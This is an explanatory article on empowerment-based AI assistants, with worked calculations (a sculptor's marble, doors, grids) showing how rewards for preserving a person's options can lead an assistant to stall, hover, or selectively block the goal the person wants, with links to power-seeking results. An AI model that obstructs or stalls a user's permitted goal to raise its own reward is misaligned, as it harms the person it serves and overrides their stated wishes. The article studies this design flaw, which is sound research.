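# Option preservation versus goal attainment in empowerment-based assistance

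## What an empowerment-based assistant is

An empowerment-based assistant is an AI system whose reward depends on how much a person could do next, not on what the person then achieves. It is designed to help people whose goals it does not know. For example, a robot that clears a blocked hallway helps anyone who walks down it, wherever they are going. But this reward can conflict with what people want when their goals reduce their options. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) give an example in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, where they discuss the risks of their own method. A couple who choose to have a child can afterwards travel to far fewer places on holiday, so an assistant rewarded for the number of destinations open to them has an incentive to hinder them from having one.

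### States, actions and time

Research on these assistants usually models the world as a Markov decision process. A state is a full description of the situation at one moment. An action is something the person or the assistant can do in that state, and the probability of each next state depends on the current state and what both of them do. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and training an assistant means searching for the policy that collects the most reward. An option here is an outcome the person could still bring about from the present state.

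Two numbers control how far ahead the assistant plans. The horizon is the number of future steps over which it counts options. The discount factor, $\gamma$, lies between 0 and 1 and multiplies the value of a reward once for each step of delay, so a reward three steps away counts for $\gamma^3$ of its full value. The closer $\gamma$ is to 1, the more weight the assistant gives to later rewards. An absorbing state is one that the world never leaves after entering it. Modellers use absorbing states for irreversible outcomes, such as a candidate having handed in an exam paper.

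### Counting options in bits

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, took their measure from the theory of communication. Treat the person's actions as messages and the state that follows as the signal that arrives. If different actions reliably produce different states, an observer who saw only the result could work out what the person had done, and the channel carries a lot of information. If everything the person tries ends the same way, it carries none. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel, the most information it could carry:

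$$\mathfrak{E}(s)=\max_{p(a)}\; I(A;S'\mid s)=\max_{p(a)}\;\big[H(S'\mid s)-H(S'\mid A,s)\big]$$

Here $s$ is the present state, $A$ is the action (or sequence of actions, if the horizon is longer than one step), and $S'$ is the state at the end of the horizon. $H$ is entropy, the amount of uncertainty in bits. The first term measures how varied the results are, and the second subtracts the variety due to chance. Klyubin and colleagues measured the result through the agent's own sensors, whereas later work on assistants mostly uses the state of the world.

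Suppose a person is in a room with four doors, each leading to a different room, and has to walk through one of them. The outcome doesn't depend on chance, so the second term is zero. The first term is largest when all four rooms are equally likely, which gives $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. If three of the doors are locked, only one outcome remains, which gives $\log_2 1 = 0$ bits. (If staying put also counts as an outcome, the figures are 2.32 bits and 1 bit.) In *Empowerment*, a survey of the early work, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) derive the general rule that in a deterministic world, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states an agent can reach.

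Empowerment depends on the outcomes a person can bring about, so counting open doors can mislead. In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) describe a robot that operates four doors, one of them too small for the person and two of them leading to the same place. Opening all four gives the person two destinations, which is 1 bit of empowerment. Randomness can reduce empowerment further. Suppose the doors lead to four different rooms, but someone reshuffles the rooms at random after the person picks a door. The person could still end up in any of the four, but their choice doesn't affect which, so both entropy terms equal 2 bits and empowerment is zero.

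With a longer horizon, position starts to matter. Suppose the person is on an open floor divided into squares and, at each step, can move north, east, south or west or stay still. Five steps allow 3,125 different sequences of actions, but they end on only 61 different squares, which gives about 5.9 bits of empowerment. From a corner, the same sequences reach only 21 squares, or about 4.4 bits. An assistant that uses this measure therefore has a reason to help people out of corners, even if it doesn't know where they want to go.

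The assistant's behaviour is part of the channel, so one agent's policy can affect another agent's empowerment. For example, the assistant can widen the channel by unlocking a door or narrow it by standing in a doorway.

The formula takes its maximum over every way the person might act, whether or not they will act in the way that attains it, so it measures what they could do. Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, illustrate this with a cliff. An agent that maximises its own empowerment may favour a spot from which it could jump off, but never jump, because the fall would leave it with fewer possibilities. Similarly, the possibility of having a child adds to the couple's score for as long as they leave it unused.

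### Why reward an assistant for this

Klyubin and colleagues were looking for a single drive that could guide very different creatures, not for a way to build assistants. They noticed that a bacterium with more sugar around it, a chimpanzee with higher rank in its troop and a person with more money in the bank all have more possibilities open to them. Players of the board game Othello had already found that, other things being equal, the player with more available moves is better off. Salge and colleagues illustrate the same intuition by observing that most people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even if they have no bottle to open.

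An assistant faces this problem on behalf of the person who owns the bottle. The usual solution is goal inference, in which the assistant estimates from the person's behaviour or words which goal they are pursuing, then helps with that one. Du and colleagues describe two ways the estimate can go wrong. The method assumes that people act roughly rationally, which they may not, and the true goal may be missing from the list of candidates. The assistant then helps efficiently with the wrong goal. In the sketch with the four doors, for example, the robot guesses door B for a person who is heading for door C. Myers and colleagues add that people sometimes do not know their goals, or change them.

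Assistance games formalize the inference problem. The human and the assistant share a reward function that only the human knows, so the assistant benefits from learning about it by interacting with the human. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) credit the framework to 2016 work by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. They object that it assumes the human has a true utility function that the assistant can identify, which is a strong assumption about most people.

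Suppose the couple tell the assistant that they want a child. In an assistance game, this is about the most useful thing they could say, and from then on the assistant earns reward by helping them. The announcement has no effect on an empowerment-based assistant, because the formula for $\mathfrak{E}(s)$ has no term for what they want. Leaving goals out protects people from an assistant that guesses them wrongly, but it also prevents the assistant from using goals that people state.

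Du and colleagues' second reason for the design is that it encourages help that leaves the person to act for themselves. A robot could carry a person down an obstructed hallway, or it could move the obstacles and let them walk. Rewarding the robot for the person's control over their surroundings favours moving the obstacles.

Underneath all this lies the assumption that options serve most goals. Myers and colleagues give it a mathematical form. They suppose that the person tends to choose better actions over worse ones, that the rewards the person might have are spread evenly over all states, and that with enough time the person can reach any state. For a $\gamma$ close enough to 1 it then follows that

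$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}}\;\le\;\frac{\beta}{e}\,\mathcal{J}$$

where $\mathcal{E}$ is a version of empowerment summed over time, $\mathcal{J}$ is the reward the person collects, averaged over all the rewards they might have had, $\beta$ measures how reliably they pick the better action, and $e$ is the constant 2.718. High empowerment thus guarantees a certain level of average reward. But the guarantee is for the average, and the couple have a particular goal. The third assumption also stops holding inside an absorbing state, from which no path leads anywhere else.

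The assumption that rewards are spread evenly also matters a lot. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) constructs a world in which it fails. One assistant lets the person flip a board of switches that are irrelevant to any goal they might have, but keeps every goal out of reach. Another freezes the switches and makes the goals reachable. When there are more switches than goals, empowerment ranks the first assistant higher. Whether options serve most goals therefore depends on which options a world contains, and a designer has to check this case by case.

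### How the proposal developed

Before work on empowerment-based assistants had properly begun, Salge and colleagues warned in their survey that an algorithm that maximises empowerment will not seek out a state that somebody wants if that state is low in empowerment. They were writing about agents that raise their own empowerment, where the remedy is to use another method for such tasks. An assistant with the same weakness would not pursue a low-empowerment state that its user wants.

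In 2017, Salge and Polani applied empowerment to the human as well as the robot. They wanted a substitute for Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics that did not require a robot to understand words like "harm". They combined three quantities: the robot's own empowerment, to keep it working; the human's empowerment, to keep the human safe and unobstructed; and the capacity of the channel from the human's actions to the robot's sensors, to keep the robot responsive. In one simulation, a laser beam blocks the human's way but cannot hurt the robot. The robot needs no programmed rule about lasers, because the human's empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam, as long as the human is near enough to want to pass.

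Du and colleagues made the idea into a training method. They add a weighted term for the person's empowerment to whatever general reward the assistant already has, such as a penalty for collisions:

$$R(s_a,s_h)=R_{\text{original}}(s_a,s_h)+c_{\text{emp}}\cdot\mathcal{E}_{\text{human}}(s_h)$$

Here $s_a$ and $s_h$ are the states of the assistant and the human, and $c_{\text{emp}}$ sets how much empowerment counts. Computing the true capacity takes too long when a person is waiting, so in their user study they replaced it with a rough stand-in, the spread of the end states in simulated futures. They describe the objective as preserving the person's "ability to achieve any eventual state". That phrase already contains the couple's difficulty, since some states can only be reached by giving up others.

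Myers and colleagues extended the approach to larger problems, including a cooking game with image input, by training neural networks to estimate how strongly the person's actions affect the future. Their measure, "effective empowerment", uses the person's current behavior, whereas the classical definition uses the behavior that would give the person the most influence. A person's habits can therefore affect the score, although it still does not include their goals.

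Heitzig and Potham moved further from the original. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), they proposed AI systems that explicitly manage human power. One behaviour they expected was that such a system would hesitate to cause irreversible change and ask for confirmation "a suitable number of times". They count this as a safety property, and it plainly is one when it prevents an accidental deletion, but it could be a nuisance or worse when the person has already thought the decision through, depending on how many times the system asks. In their 2026 paper, they argue that channel capacity isn't clearly connected to attaining goals, and they replace it with a measure built from the chances of reaching each of many possible goals.

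### Empowerment now and empowerment over time

The formula for $\mathfrak{E}(s)$ scores a single state, and an assistant can use such scores in more than one way. Salge and Polani describe a greedy strategy: look at the states that could come next and take the action that leads to the best of them. They also mention planning a route to the highest-scoring state anywhere, which is infeasible in most worlds of any size. Myers and colleagues have the assistant maximise a discounted sum, which in outline is

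$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,\mathfrak{E}(s_t)$$

with their effective version in place of $\mathfrak{E}$. The difference can reverse what the assistant does. Imagine a building where every room on the ground floor has four doors to four different rooms, so that the person has 2 bits wherever they go. There is also a corridor with a single door at its far end, worth 0 bits, and beyond it lies an upper floor where every room has sixteen doors, worth 4 bits. A greedy assistant that looks one step ahead compares 2 with 0 and keeps the person out of the corridor. Summed from the next step on, staying downstairs is worth $2/(1-\gamma)$ and taking the corridor is worth $4\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. The corridor wins whenever $\gamma$ exceeds one half; at $\gamma = 0.9$ the totals are 20 and 36.

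A longer horizon also raises the corridor's score, but in a different way. Over two steps, the corridor itself is worth 4 bits, because sixteen rooms are within reach. Horizon and discount factor are therefore easy to confuse, and in the method of Myers and colleagues $\gamma$ both weights the sum and sets how far into the future, on average, an action's effects are measured.

These choices limit how much a result about empowerment can show about an assistant's behavior. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare scores at one fixed state, but note that an objective used in practice would sum scores over all the states that the assistant's policy leads to, which can change how a policy ranks. Summing helps a person who passes through a state with few options on the way to one with more, but not a person whose options shrink permanently. A higher $\gamma$ makes the permanent case worse, because it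 gives more weight to every later step at which the options are still missing.

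## Why reaching a goal lowers measured empowerment

A sculptor has a single block of marble. She can leave it uncut or turn it into a horse, a lion, an owl or, by striking it in the wrong place, rubble. She can't undo a cut, so each of these four results is an absorbing state. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose that each result takes one step and always comes out as she intends, and that nothing else matters. This example is invented, and its numbers are original calculations from the published formulas, not results from any paper.

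Before the sculptor picks up the chisel, she can reach five end states, counting the uncut block. The world is deterministic, so her empowerment is $\log_2 5 = 2.32$ bits. If she wants the horse and carves it, every action then leads to the same state, a finished horse, and her empowerment falls to $\log_2 1 = 0$ bits.

Reaching a goal lowers measured empowerment because the formula measures only future control and has no term for what earlier actions have already brought about. Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with a hiker in *The Geometry of Empowerment*. A hiker who maximises the classical measure, which they call potential empowerment, climbs to a summit with many trails leading down and stays there. Taking one of the trails uses the control that the summit offered, and the hiker cannot easily regain it if the hill is harder to climb than to descend.

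Potential empowerment drops when the sculptor makes the cut. Effective empowerment, which depends on her actual behaviour, can drop sooner. If she is certain to carve the horse, her actions don't vary, so they carry no information about the result, and her effective empowerment is 0 bits even before she cuts the marble. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues make the general point that once the goal is given, someone who pursues it without randomness generates no information from actions to outcomes.

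A real sculptor can affect more than one block of marble. Suppose she can also bring about any of 1,000 unrelated outcomes, whatever she carves. She then has 5,000 possible combinations (12.29 bits) before carving the horse and 1,000 (9.97 bits) afterward. Her score stays well above zero, but she still loses 2.32 bits, because the score is logarithmic and the unrelated outcomes add 9.97 bits both before and after carving. An assistant that compares finishing with not finishing uses this 2.32-bit difference.

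### The same zero for every ending

The sculptor's empowerment falls to 0 bits whether she carves the horse she wants, carves an owl she dislikes because a client insisted on it, or shatters the block. Before the cut, rubble counts as much as the horse, so preventing her from ruining the marble would lower her empowerment from 2.32 bits to 2.

Having zero empowerment in every terminal state is useful for an agent that has to keep itself going. Salge and colleagues equate vanishing empowerment with the agent's death, and they see this as a natural drive to avoid dying. The simulations in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) support this view. An agent in a world of movable blocks and flowing lava had no programmed rule against touching lava, but it never touched any, because a dead agent's choices have no effect. It even built a bridge over the lava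 through steps that each raised its empowerment. Jung, Polani and Stone (2012), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, use the same property to balance a pole, where letting the system fail corresponds to zero empowerment. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) extends the principle from avoiding single terminal states to avoiding any course of action likely to reduce later options.

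In these tasks the designer wants the system to keep running indefinitely, and no ending is a success. A finished statue is a success, but it has the same transitions as a dead agent, because no action changes the state in either case. Empowerment depends only on transition probabilities, so swapping the labels "horse" and "rubble" in the model leaves every score unchanged. The same is true of any measure computed from transitions alone, so distinguishing the two outcomes requires information about what the sculptor wants, not a different horizon or discount factor.

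### How far ahead the measure counts

With the marble in front of her, she can end with the same five results however many steps she has. At every horizon, the score is 2.32 bits before the cut and 0 bits afterwards.

The horizon starts to matter when the goal is further away. Put the block in a quarry several days' walk from her house, with one step per day and the cut as the last step. Count only the condition of the block as the outcome, and ignore where she is on the road. The definition allows this, since it leaves open what the observer of the result can perceive; Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, describe the quantity as the options "available and visible" to an organism. Her empowerment in bits is then:

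| Steps left until the work is finished | Horizon of 1 | Horizon of 3 | Horizon of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 2.32 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 2.32 |
| 3 | 0 | 2.32 | 2.32 |
| 2 | 0 | 2.32 | 2.32 |
| 1 | 2.32 | 2.32 | 2.32 |
| 0 (finished) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The goal adds nothing to her score while it is beyond the horizon. Once it is within the horizon, walking closer does not lower her score, but making the cut removes everything the goal had added. With a short horizon, her score is also the same whether the work is out of reach or done. Salge and colleagues report a similar effect in a simulated world where the agent can push a box, which does not affect the agent's score when it lies beyond the horizon.

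Approaching the goal leaves empowerment unchanged only because the road serves all four results equally. Many real projects lose options along the way. Roughing out a four-legged shape, for example, would rule out the owl before the horse was finished, so some of the loss in empowerment would come earlier.

Ji and colleagues replace the fixed horizon with a discount factor. They measure the person's influence on the state at a random future moment, with later moments less likely, so distant goals fade gradually and there is no cut-off. If the work is $d$ steps away, the chance that the random moment falls after its completion is $g=\gamma^d$. For the quarry, the capacity works out as

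$$\log_2\!\left(1+4\cdot 2^{-h(g)/g}\right)$$

where $h(g)$ is the entropy of an event with probability $g$. At $\gamma = 0.9$ this gives 0.25 bits from twenty steps away, 0.70 bits from ten and 1.92 bits from one. So the score rises all the way to the quarry, then falls to zero when she finishes.

A very long horizon instead removes the differences in empowerment that a person could undo by walking and keeps the irreversible ones. In a maze of 100 squares, Salge and colleagues show that five-step empowerment ranges from 3.46 to 5.52 bits, depending on how central a square is. With a horizon of 100 steps, the agent can reach every square from every other, so the score is $\log_2 100 = 6.64$ bits everywhere. They call this flattening the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", since an agent that can do anything has no reason to prefer one place to another. Now suppose that one corner square is a pit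 that nobody can climb out of. The other 99 squares keep their 6.64 bits and the pit has none, so the only difference left is the irreversible one.

Limited computing power often keeps the horizon short. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) points out that each further step multiplies the number of action sequences by the number of actions available. With five actions, ten steps give 9.8 million sequences and twenty give about 95 trillion. An assistant that relies on exact calculation will therefore miss many distant losses, such as the end of a project that takes years.

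When there is a fixed deadline, waiting also lowers measured empowerment. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues count whole histories instead of end states, so finishing on Monday and finishing on Tuesday are different outcomes. In their example with four goals and three steps, there are twelve ways to finish and one way never to finish, which gives $\log_2 13 = 3.70$ bits. If the three steps are a fixed deadline, each step spent waiting removes four outcomes. The count falls from 13 to 9, 5 and then 1, and empowerment falls from 3.70 bits to 3.17, 2.32 and then 0. A sculptor who leaves the block uncut until the deadline passes therefore ends with zero empowerment, as does one who finishes.

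### Endings that can be undone

If the sculptor works in clay, she can soften a finished figure and start again. Suppose this takes $m$ steps and a half-softened figure still counts as finished. Her empowerment just after finishing then depends on how the horizon $n$ compares with $m$.

- If $n$ is less than $m$, she can't get back to raw clay in time, and her score is 0 bits, exactly as with marble.
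- If $n$ equals $m$, she can end with either the finished figure or raw clay, which is 1 bit.
- If $n$ is greater than $m$, all five results are within reach again, and she has the full 2.32 bits.

If clay takes three days to soften, finishing a figure doesn't lower empowerment measured over a five-day horizon. Over a two-day horizon, the loss of options looks permanent, although it lasts only until the figure is soft enough to become raw clay again within two days. The same act can therefore register as a total loss or no loss, depending on the horizon the designer chose, often to limit computing time.

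A goal can also restart the world. Jung and colleagues compute three-step empowerment for a simulated taxi that carries passengers between four marked places on a five-by-five grid. With a passenger on board, the squares around the destination score higher, because dropping the passenger off is something the taxi can do only there. In this case delivery is also no dead end: the simulation puts the taxi back in the centre and generates a new passenger. If the taxi stopped for good after its first delivery, the chance to deliver would still add an outcome beforehand, but the delivery itself would lead to a state worth 0 bits. (Goals that open up new options of their own are a separate matter, and a later section takes them up.)

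### POWER, a measure based on rewards

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define another measure of what an agent could do. They wanted to prove that for most goals an agent might have, the best policy keeps options open, and for that they needed a formal version of "the ability to achieve a range of goals". Their measure, POWER, averages over many possible rewards:

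$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big]$$

The reward function $R$ assigns a reward to every state, and $\mathbb{E}_R$ is the average over the reward functions the agent might have. $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the largest total discounted reward that any policy could collect starting from $s$. Turner and colleagues subtract $R(s)$, the reward of the present state, because the agent cannot control which state it starts in. The factor in front keeps the total from growing without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

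In the marble example, suppose the reward of each of the five states is drawn independently and uniformly from between 0 and 1. Before the cut, the sculptor can reach any of the five states in the next step and stay there, so for each reward function she picks the best of the five. The highest of $k$ such draws averages $k/(k+1)$, which gives a POWER of 5/6. After the cut, only one state is left, and a single draw averages 1/2, so POWER falls to 1/2. These values hold at any discount factor between 0 and 1. Turner and colleagues also give 1/2 for a terminal state in one of their examples.

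So POWER also falls when she finishes, by 1/3. But the fall has a ceiling. However many options a person gives up, POWER can't drop by more than 1/2 in a world of this kind, whereas the loss of empowerment keeps growing:

| End states open before finishing | Empowerment lost (bits) | POWER lost |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.167 |
| 5 | 2.32 | 0.333 |
| 100 | 6.64 | 0.490 |
| 1,000 | 9.97 | 0.499 |

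The columns are in different units, so their sizes can't be compared directly, but the losses grow differently. Going from 100 options to 1,000 adds more than 3 bits to the empowerment lost by finishing. It adds less than 0.01 to the POWER lost, because the best of 1,000 random rewards is barely better than the best of 100.

Turner and colleagues prefer POWER to empowerment partly because empowerment depends on an arbitrary choice of horizon. They construct a small world in which a state's empowerment depends on whether the number of steps is odd or even, so it never converges as the horizon grows. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) conjectures, however, that empowerment is a lower bound on POWER in deterministic worlds with an absorbing state, since an agent can at least choose the best of the states it can reach.

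Reaching a goal lowers POWER only slightly if the result can be undone and the agent is patient. Turner and colleagues prove that when two states can each reach the other in one step with certainty, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, their POWER differs by at most $1-\gamma$. By similar reasoning, finishing something that takes $m$ steps to undo can lower POWER by at most $1-\gamma^m$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, finishing a figure that takes ten steps to soften lowers POWER by less than 0.1, compared with 0.33 for marble.

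The formula also assumes that the person would always choose and carry out the best policy, which overestimates most people. Turner and colleagues note that it seems wrong to say that someone has the power to win the lottery just because some choice of ticket would win. They define a version that uses the policies an agent actually knows, and they apply it to a world with five endings. When rewards are uniformly distributed, an agent that acts at random has a POWER of 1/2, one that can find three of the endings has 3/4, and one that knows the way to all five has 5/6. Reaching an ending leaves each of them with 1/2, so the most capable person loses the most, and someone who would have picked at random loses nothing.

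With evenly spread rewards, POWER is no better than empowerment at distinguishing a horse from rubble, since both endings score 1/2. Unlike empowerment, though, POWER can account for what the person wants. Suppose there is a probability $q$ that the sculptor cares only about the horse (reward 1 for the horse, 0 for everything else), and that otherwise her rewards are evenly spread as before. Carving the horse then lowers POWER by $(1-q)/3$. At $q = 0.9$ that is a loss of 0.03, while carving the lion lowers POWER by 0.93. Even at $q = 1$, when her wishes are fully known, the finished horse has only the same POWER as the uncut block, because she could have carved the horse from the block.

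## When the assistant helps, stalls or blocks

Suppose the sculptor has an assistant that maximises her empowerment. She wants the horse and tries to carve it at every step. The assistant picks one of three behaviours at the start and keeps to it. If it helps by holding the marble steady, she finishes at the next step. If it stalls, leaving her to work alone, she finishes with probability 0.1 at each step. If it blocks her by locking the chisel away, she never finishes. As before, the figures for the sculptor are original arithmetic, not results from any paper.

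Let $p$ be her chance of finishing at each step. After $t$ steps she is still unfinished with probability $(1-p)^t$. She has $E=\log_2 5=2.32$ bits while the block is uncut and 0 bits afterwards, so the discounted sum of her empowerment is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t(1-p)^tE=\frac{E}{1-\gamma(1-p)}$$

With a discount factor of 0.9, this gives:

| The assistant's choice | Chance of finishing per step | Sum of empowerment (bits) |
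|---|---|---|
| Help | 1 | 2.32 |
| Stall | 0.1 | 12.2 |
| Block | 0 | 23.2 |

Blocking scores ten times as much as helping. With a discount factor of 0.99, blocking scores 232 bits, a hundred times as much as helping, which still scores 2.32 bits.

Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant on a sum of this kind in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*. In their small simulated grids, whenever a person reaches a goal, a new one appears on another square. Reaching a goal therefore never ends anyone's choices, so preserving choices gives the assistant no reason to prevent it.

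### How much weight empowerment can have

Few designers would reward empowerment alone. Suppose the assistant also earns a reward of 1 when the sculptor finishes the horse, and each bit of empowerment counts for $c$. This has the same form as the reward that Du and colleagues use, a general reward plus weighted empowerment. At each unfinished step the assistant collects $cE$. With probability $p$ she then finishes, and the reward arrives one step later, when it is worth $\gamma$. Otherwise the situation repeats. The assistant's total $J$ therefore satisfies $J=cE+\gamma p+\gamma(1-p)J$, which gives

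$$J(p)=\frac{\gamma p+cE}{1-\gamma(1-p)}$$

Helping earns $\gamma+cE$ and blocking earns $cE/(1-\gamma)$. Helping is better when

$$c<\frac{1-\gamma}{E}$$

That is 0.043 at a discount factor of 0.9 and 0.0043 at 0.99, because a single reward of 1 is worth as much as a reward of $1-\gamma$ at every step forever, and an uncut block gives $cE$ at every step. As the discount factor rises, a smaller reward per step is enough to outweigh one finished horse.

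Strictly, $E$ in this condition is the empowerment that finishing removes, so the 1,000 unrelated outcomes from the previous section don't affect it as long as the assistant keeps collecting reward for them after the horse is done. If there were 100 possible results instead of five, finishing would remove 6.64 bits and the threshold would fall to 0.015. If the horse were worth 10 instead of 1, the threshold would be ten times as high. A weight that is safe for one task can therefore be too high for another with more alternatives or a smaller reward.

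Stalling always ranks second, between full help and blocking. The slope of $J(p)$ has the sign of $(1-\gamma)-cE$ for every $p$, so $J(p)$ rises steadily from $p=0$ to $p=1$ below the same threshold, where full help is best, and falls steadily above it, where blocking is best.

It comes first only if blocking has a cost, such as the effort of guarding the chisel or a penalty for disobedience. (Stalling can also be best when help is expensive, but then options have nothing to do with it.) Suppose blocking costs 1 in total, as much as the horse is worth. At a discount factor of 0.9, the totals are:

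| Weight $c$ | Help | Stall | Block for free | Block at a cost of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.46 | −0.54 |
| 0.1 | 1.13 | 1.70 | 2.32 | 1.32 |
| 0.2 | 1.36 | 2.92 | 4.64 | 3.64 |

With this penalty, stalling is the assistant's best option for weights between 0.043 and 0.134. In that range, penalising open obstruction replaces an assistant that locks the chisel away with one that never holds the marble, so it doesn't restore help. The second kind is harder to catch because it only fails to do something. When the weight was too high, the copilot that Du and colleagues trained for a simulated moon lander similarly hovered instead of landing.

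A designer could also lower the assistant's discount factor. Lowering it to 0.5 raises the threshold to 0.22, but an assistant that gives less weight to later steps plans badly. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* tests this in a grid where the assistant moves blocks out of a person's way. A greedy version that ignores later steps does far worse than one with a discount factor of 0.9.

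Impatience also explains an apparent contradiction. Heitzig and Potham claim that a robot maximising a discounted channel capacity would obey an order right away. In their example, the robot gives no weight to later states, so the options that a person loses by finishing don't affect its choice.

### If blocking counts as a loss of options

An obvious objection to all these calculations is that they give the sculptor a score of 2.32 bits while the chisel is locked away, although she can't carve anything without it. She has lost her options, so a correct measure of empowerment should give her a lower score.

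Whether an empowerment reward discourages the assistant from overriding the person depends on how the designer computes it. In the moon-lander experiment, Du and colleagues reward the copilot for the spread of the lander's final positions over ten random simulated flights from the current state. The pilot and copilot steer the same craft, and the random flights don't depend on which of them is in charge, so the copilot can override the pilot without losing any of this reward.

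Other definitions include the assistant's behaviour. Yang and colleagues write the assistant's policy $\pi_A$ into the score itself:

$$E^H(s;\pi_A)=I(A_{0:H-1};S_H\mid S_0=s)$$

Here $A_{0:H-1}$ is the person's sequence of actions over a horizon of $H$ steps, and $S_H$ is the state at the end. The information is computed from what happens when everyone, including the assistant, follows their actual policy.

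The sculptor's score at each step can be measured as the classical capacity over one step, with the assistant's policy as part of the channel. An assistant that prevents every cut leaves one possible result, the uncut block, so her score is 0 bits at every step and in total, which is lower than with helping. Stalling on everything also no longer scores higher than helping. If each cut succeeds only one time in ten, her capacity is 0.20 bits, and the sum is 1.1 bits, compared with 2.32 for helping. The objection is therefore right about an assistant that obstructs everything.

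It fails for an assistant that obstructs only one thing. Suppose the assistant helps with the lion, the owl and the rubble, but takes the chisel away when she starts on a horse. She can still reach four results, counting the uncut block, so she has 2 bits. If she holds out for the horse, she keeps those 2 bits at every step, and the sum is 20. If the assistant helps her carve the horse, the sum is 2.32. Preventing the one thing she wants lowers her empowerment by only 0.32 bits per step and keeps her remaining options open for ever.

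This depends on her waiting. If she gives up on the horse and carves the lion immediately, the sum is only 2 bits, and blocking was a mistake by the assistant's own standard. But selective blocking beats helping unless her chance of settling for something else is above about 85% at each step. Waiting is also plausible, at least in simulation. When a goal-inferring assistant in Du and colleagues' grid mistakenly pushed a block onto the true goal, the simulated person stood next to it and waited, and the run made no further progress.

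With a reward of 1 for a finished horse, whether helping is best again depends on the weight $c$. Helping earns $0.9+2.32c$ and selective blocking earns $20c$, so helping is best when $c$ is below 0.051. The threshold was 0.043 when the channel left out the assistant's behaviour. Including that behaviour rules out the crudest obstruction but barely widens the range of weights the designer can use.

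### Why knowing the goal can make it worse

Knowing that she wants a horse makes the assistant less likely to get in her way if that knowledge changes what the assistant is rewarded for. If the assistant is still rewarded for her empowerment, the knowledge only helps it predict what she will do, including which option she is about to use.

If an assistant doesn't know her goal and stops her whenever she starts on something, every action leaves the block uncut, so her empowerment is 0 bits. To keep her empowerment high while still preventing her from reaching her goal, the assistant has to leave most options open and rule out the one she wants in advance, which requires knowing what it is.

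An assistant that doesn't know her goal still has some incentive to block her. Suppose she is equally likely to want the horse, the lion or the owl, carves it at once if she can, and waits if she can't. An assistant that blocks one of the three at random averages 8 bits, since it gets 20 if it blocks the one she wants and 2 if it doesn't. Blocking two of them averages 11.1 bits, the most it can get without knowing her goal. If it knows her goal, it gets 20.

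Effective empowerment has a different problem. Obstructing a person who knows what she wants can raise the score simply by making her behaviour less predictable. While the sculptor is certain to carve the horse, her effective empowerment is already 0 bits, so helping her doesn't raise the score. If the assistant blocks the horse and this leaves her undecided, equally likely at each step to carve the lion, carve the owl or wait, her actions lead to three different results. The score is then 1.58 bits a step until she settles on a carving, or 2.26 bits in sum. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) still uses effective empowerment as a training objective, for coding assistants.

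Even when the channel includes the assistant's behaviour, it protects only the people whose empowerment the assistant maximises. Yang and colleagues put a bystander in the grid with the user. In one of the layouts where the bystander lost the most, the assistant, which could push boxes but not pull them, ended up standing on the bystander's goal for the rest of the episode while the bystander kept trying to get there. The user lost nothing by this, so the assistant's objective did not penalise it. Yang and colleagues then rewarded the assistant for the sum of both people's empowerment. This raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the 106 layouts where the original assistant had lowered it and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user collected significantly less reward.

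### What happens to the sum at the end

In many training set-ups, the modeller ends the episode when the task is done, and the assistant collects no further reward. This makes no difference for a sculptor with one block of marble and nothing else, because a finished horse is worth 0 bits anyway. It does matter for a sculptor with 1,000 unrelated outcomes open to her. She keeps 9.97 of her 12.29 bits after the cut, but the assistant gets no credit for them if the episode stops. Finishing is then scored as if it destroyed all her options, and the threshold on $c$ falls from 0.043 to 0.0081, which makes helping about five times harder to justify.

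Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, give a formula that deals with this. They wanted an agent to do its own task without ruining the world for later ones, so they added a reward for being able to carry out possible future tasks:

$$r_{\text{aux}}(s)=\beta\,D(s)\sum_iF(i)\,V_i^*(s)$$

Each future task $i$ is to reach a particular state. $F(i)$ is the probability of that task, and $V_i^*(s)$ is $\gamma$ raised to the number of steps needed to reach that state from $s$ (or the expected value of that power, if chance is involved). The weight $\beta$ sets how much future tasks matter compared with the current one. The factor $D(s)$ is 1 if $s$ is terminal and $1-\gamma$ otherwise.

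Krakovna and colleagues interpret $\gamma$ as the probability that the current task continues for another step. At each ordinary step, a future task replaces the current one with probability $1-\gamma$, and at a terminal state this happens with certainty. Either way, the agent gets credit for future tasks once, whereas an assistant that sums raw empowerment gets credit again at every step it delays.

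In the marble example, let the five states be equally likely future tasks. From the uncut block, one task is already achieved and four are a step away, so the sum in the formula is $(1+4\gamma)/5$. From the finished horse it is $1/5$. Blocking forever collects $\beta(1+4\gamma)/5$ in total. Helping collects $1-\gamma$ of that amount at the first step, then $\gamma\beta/5$ for the horse's terminal state and $\gamma$ for finishing. Helping is best when

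$$\beta<\frac{5}{4\gamma}$$

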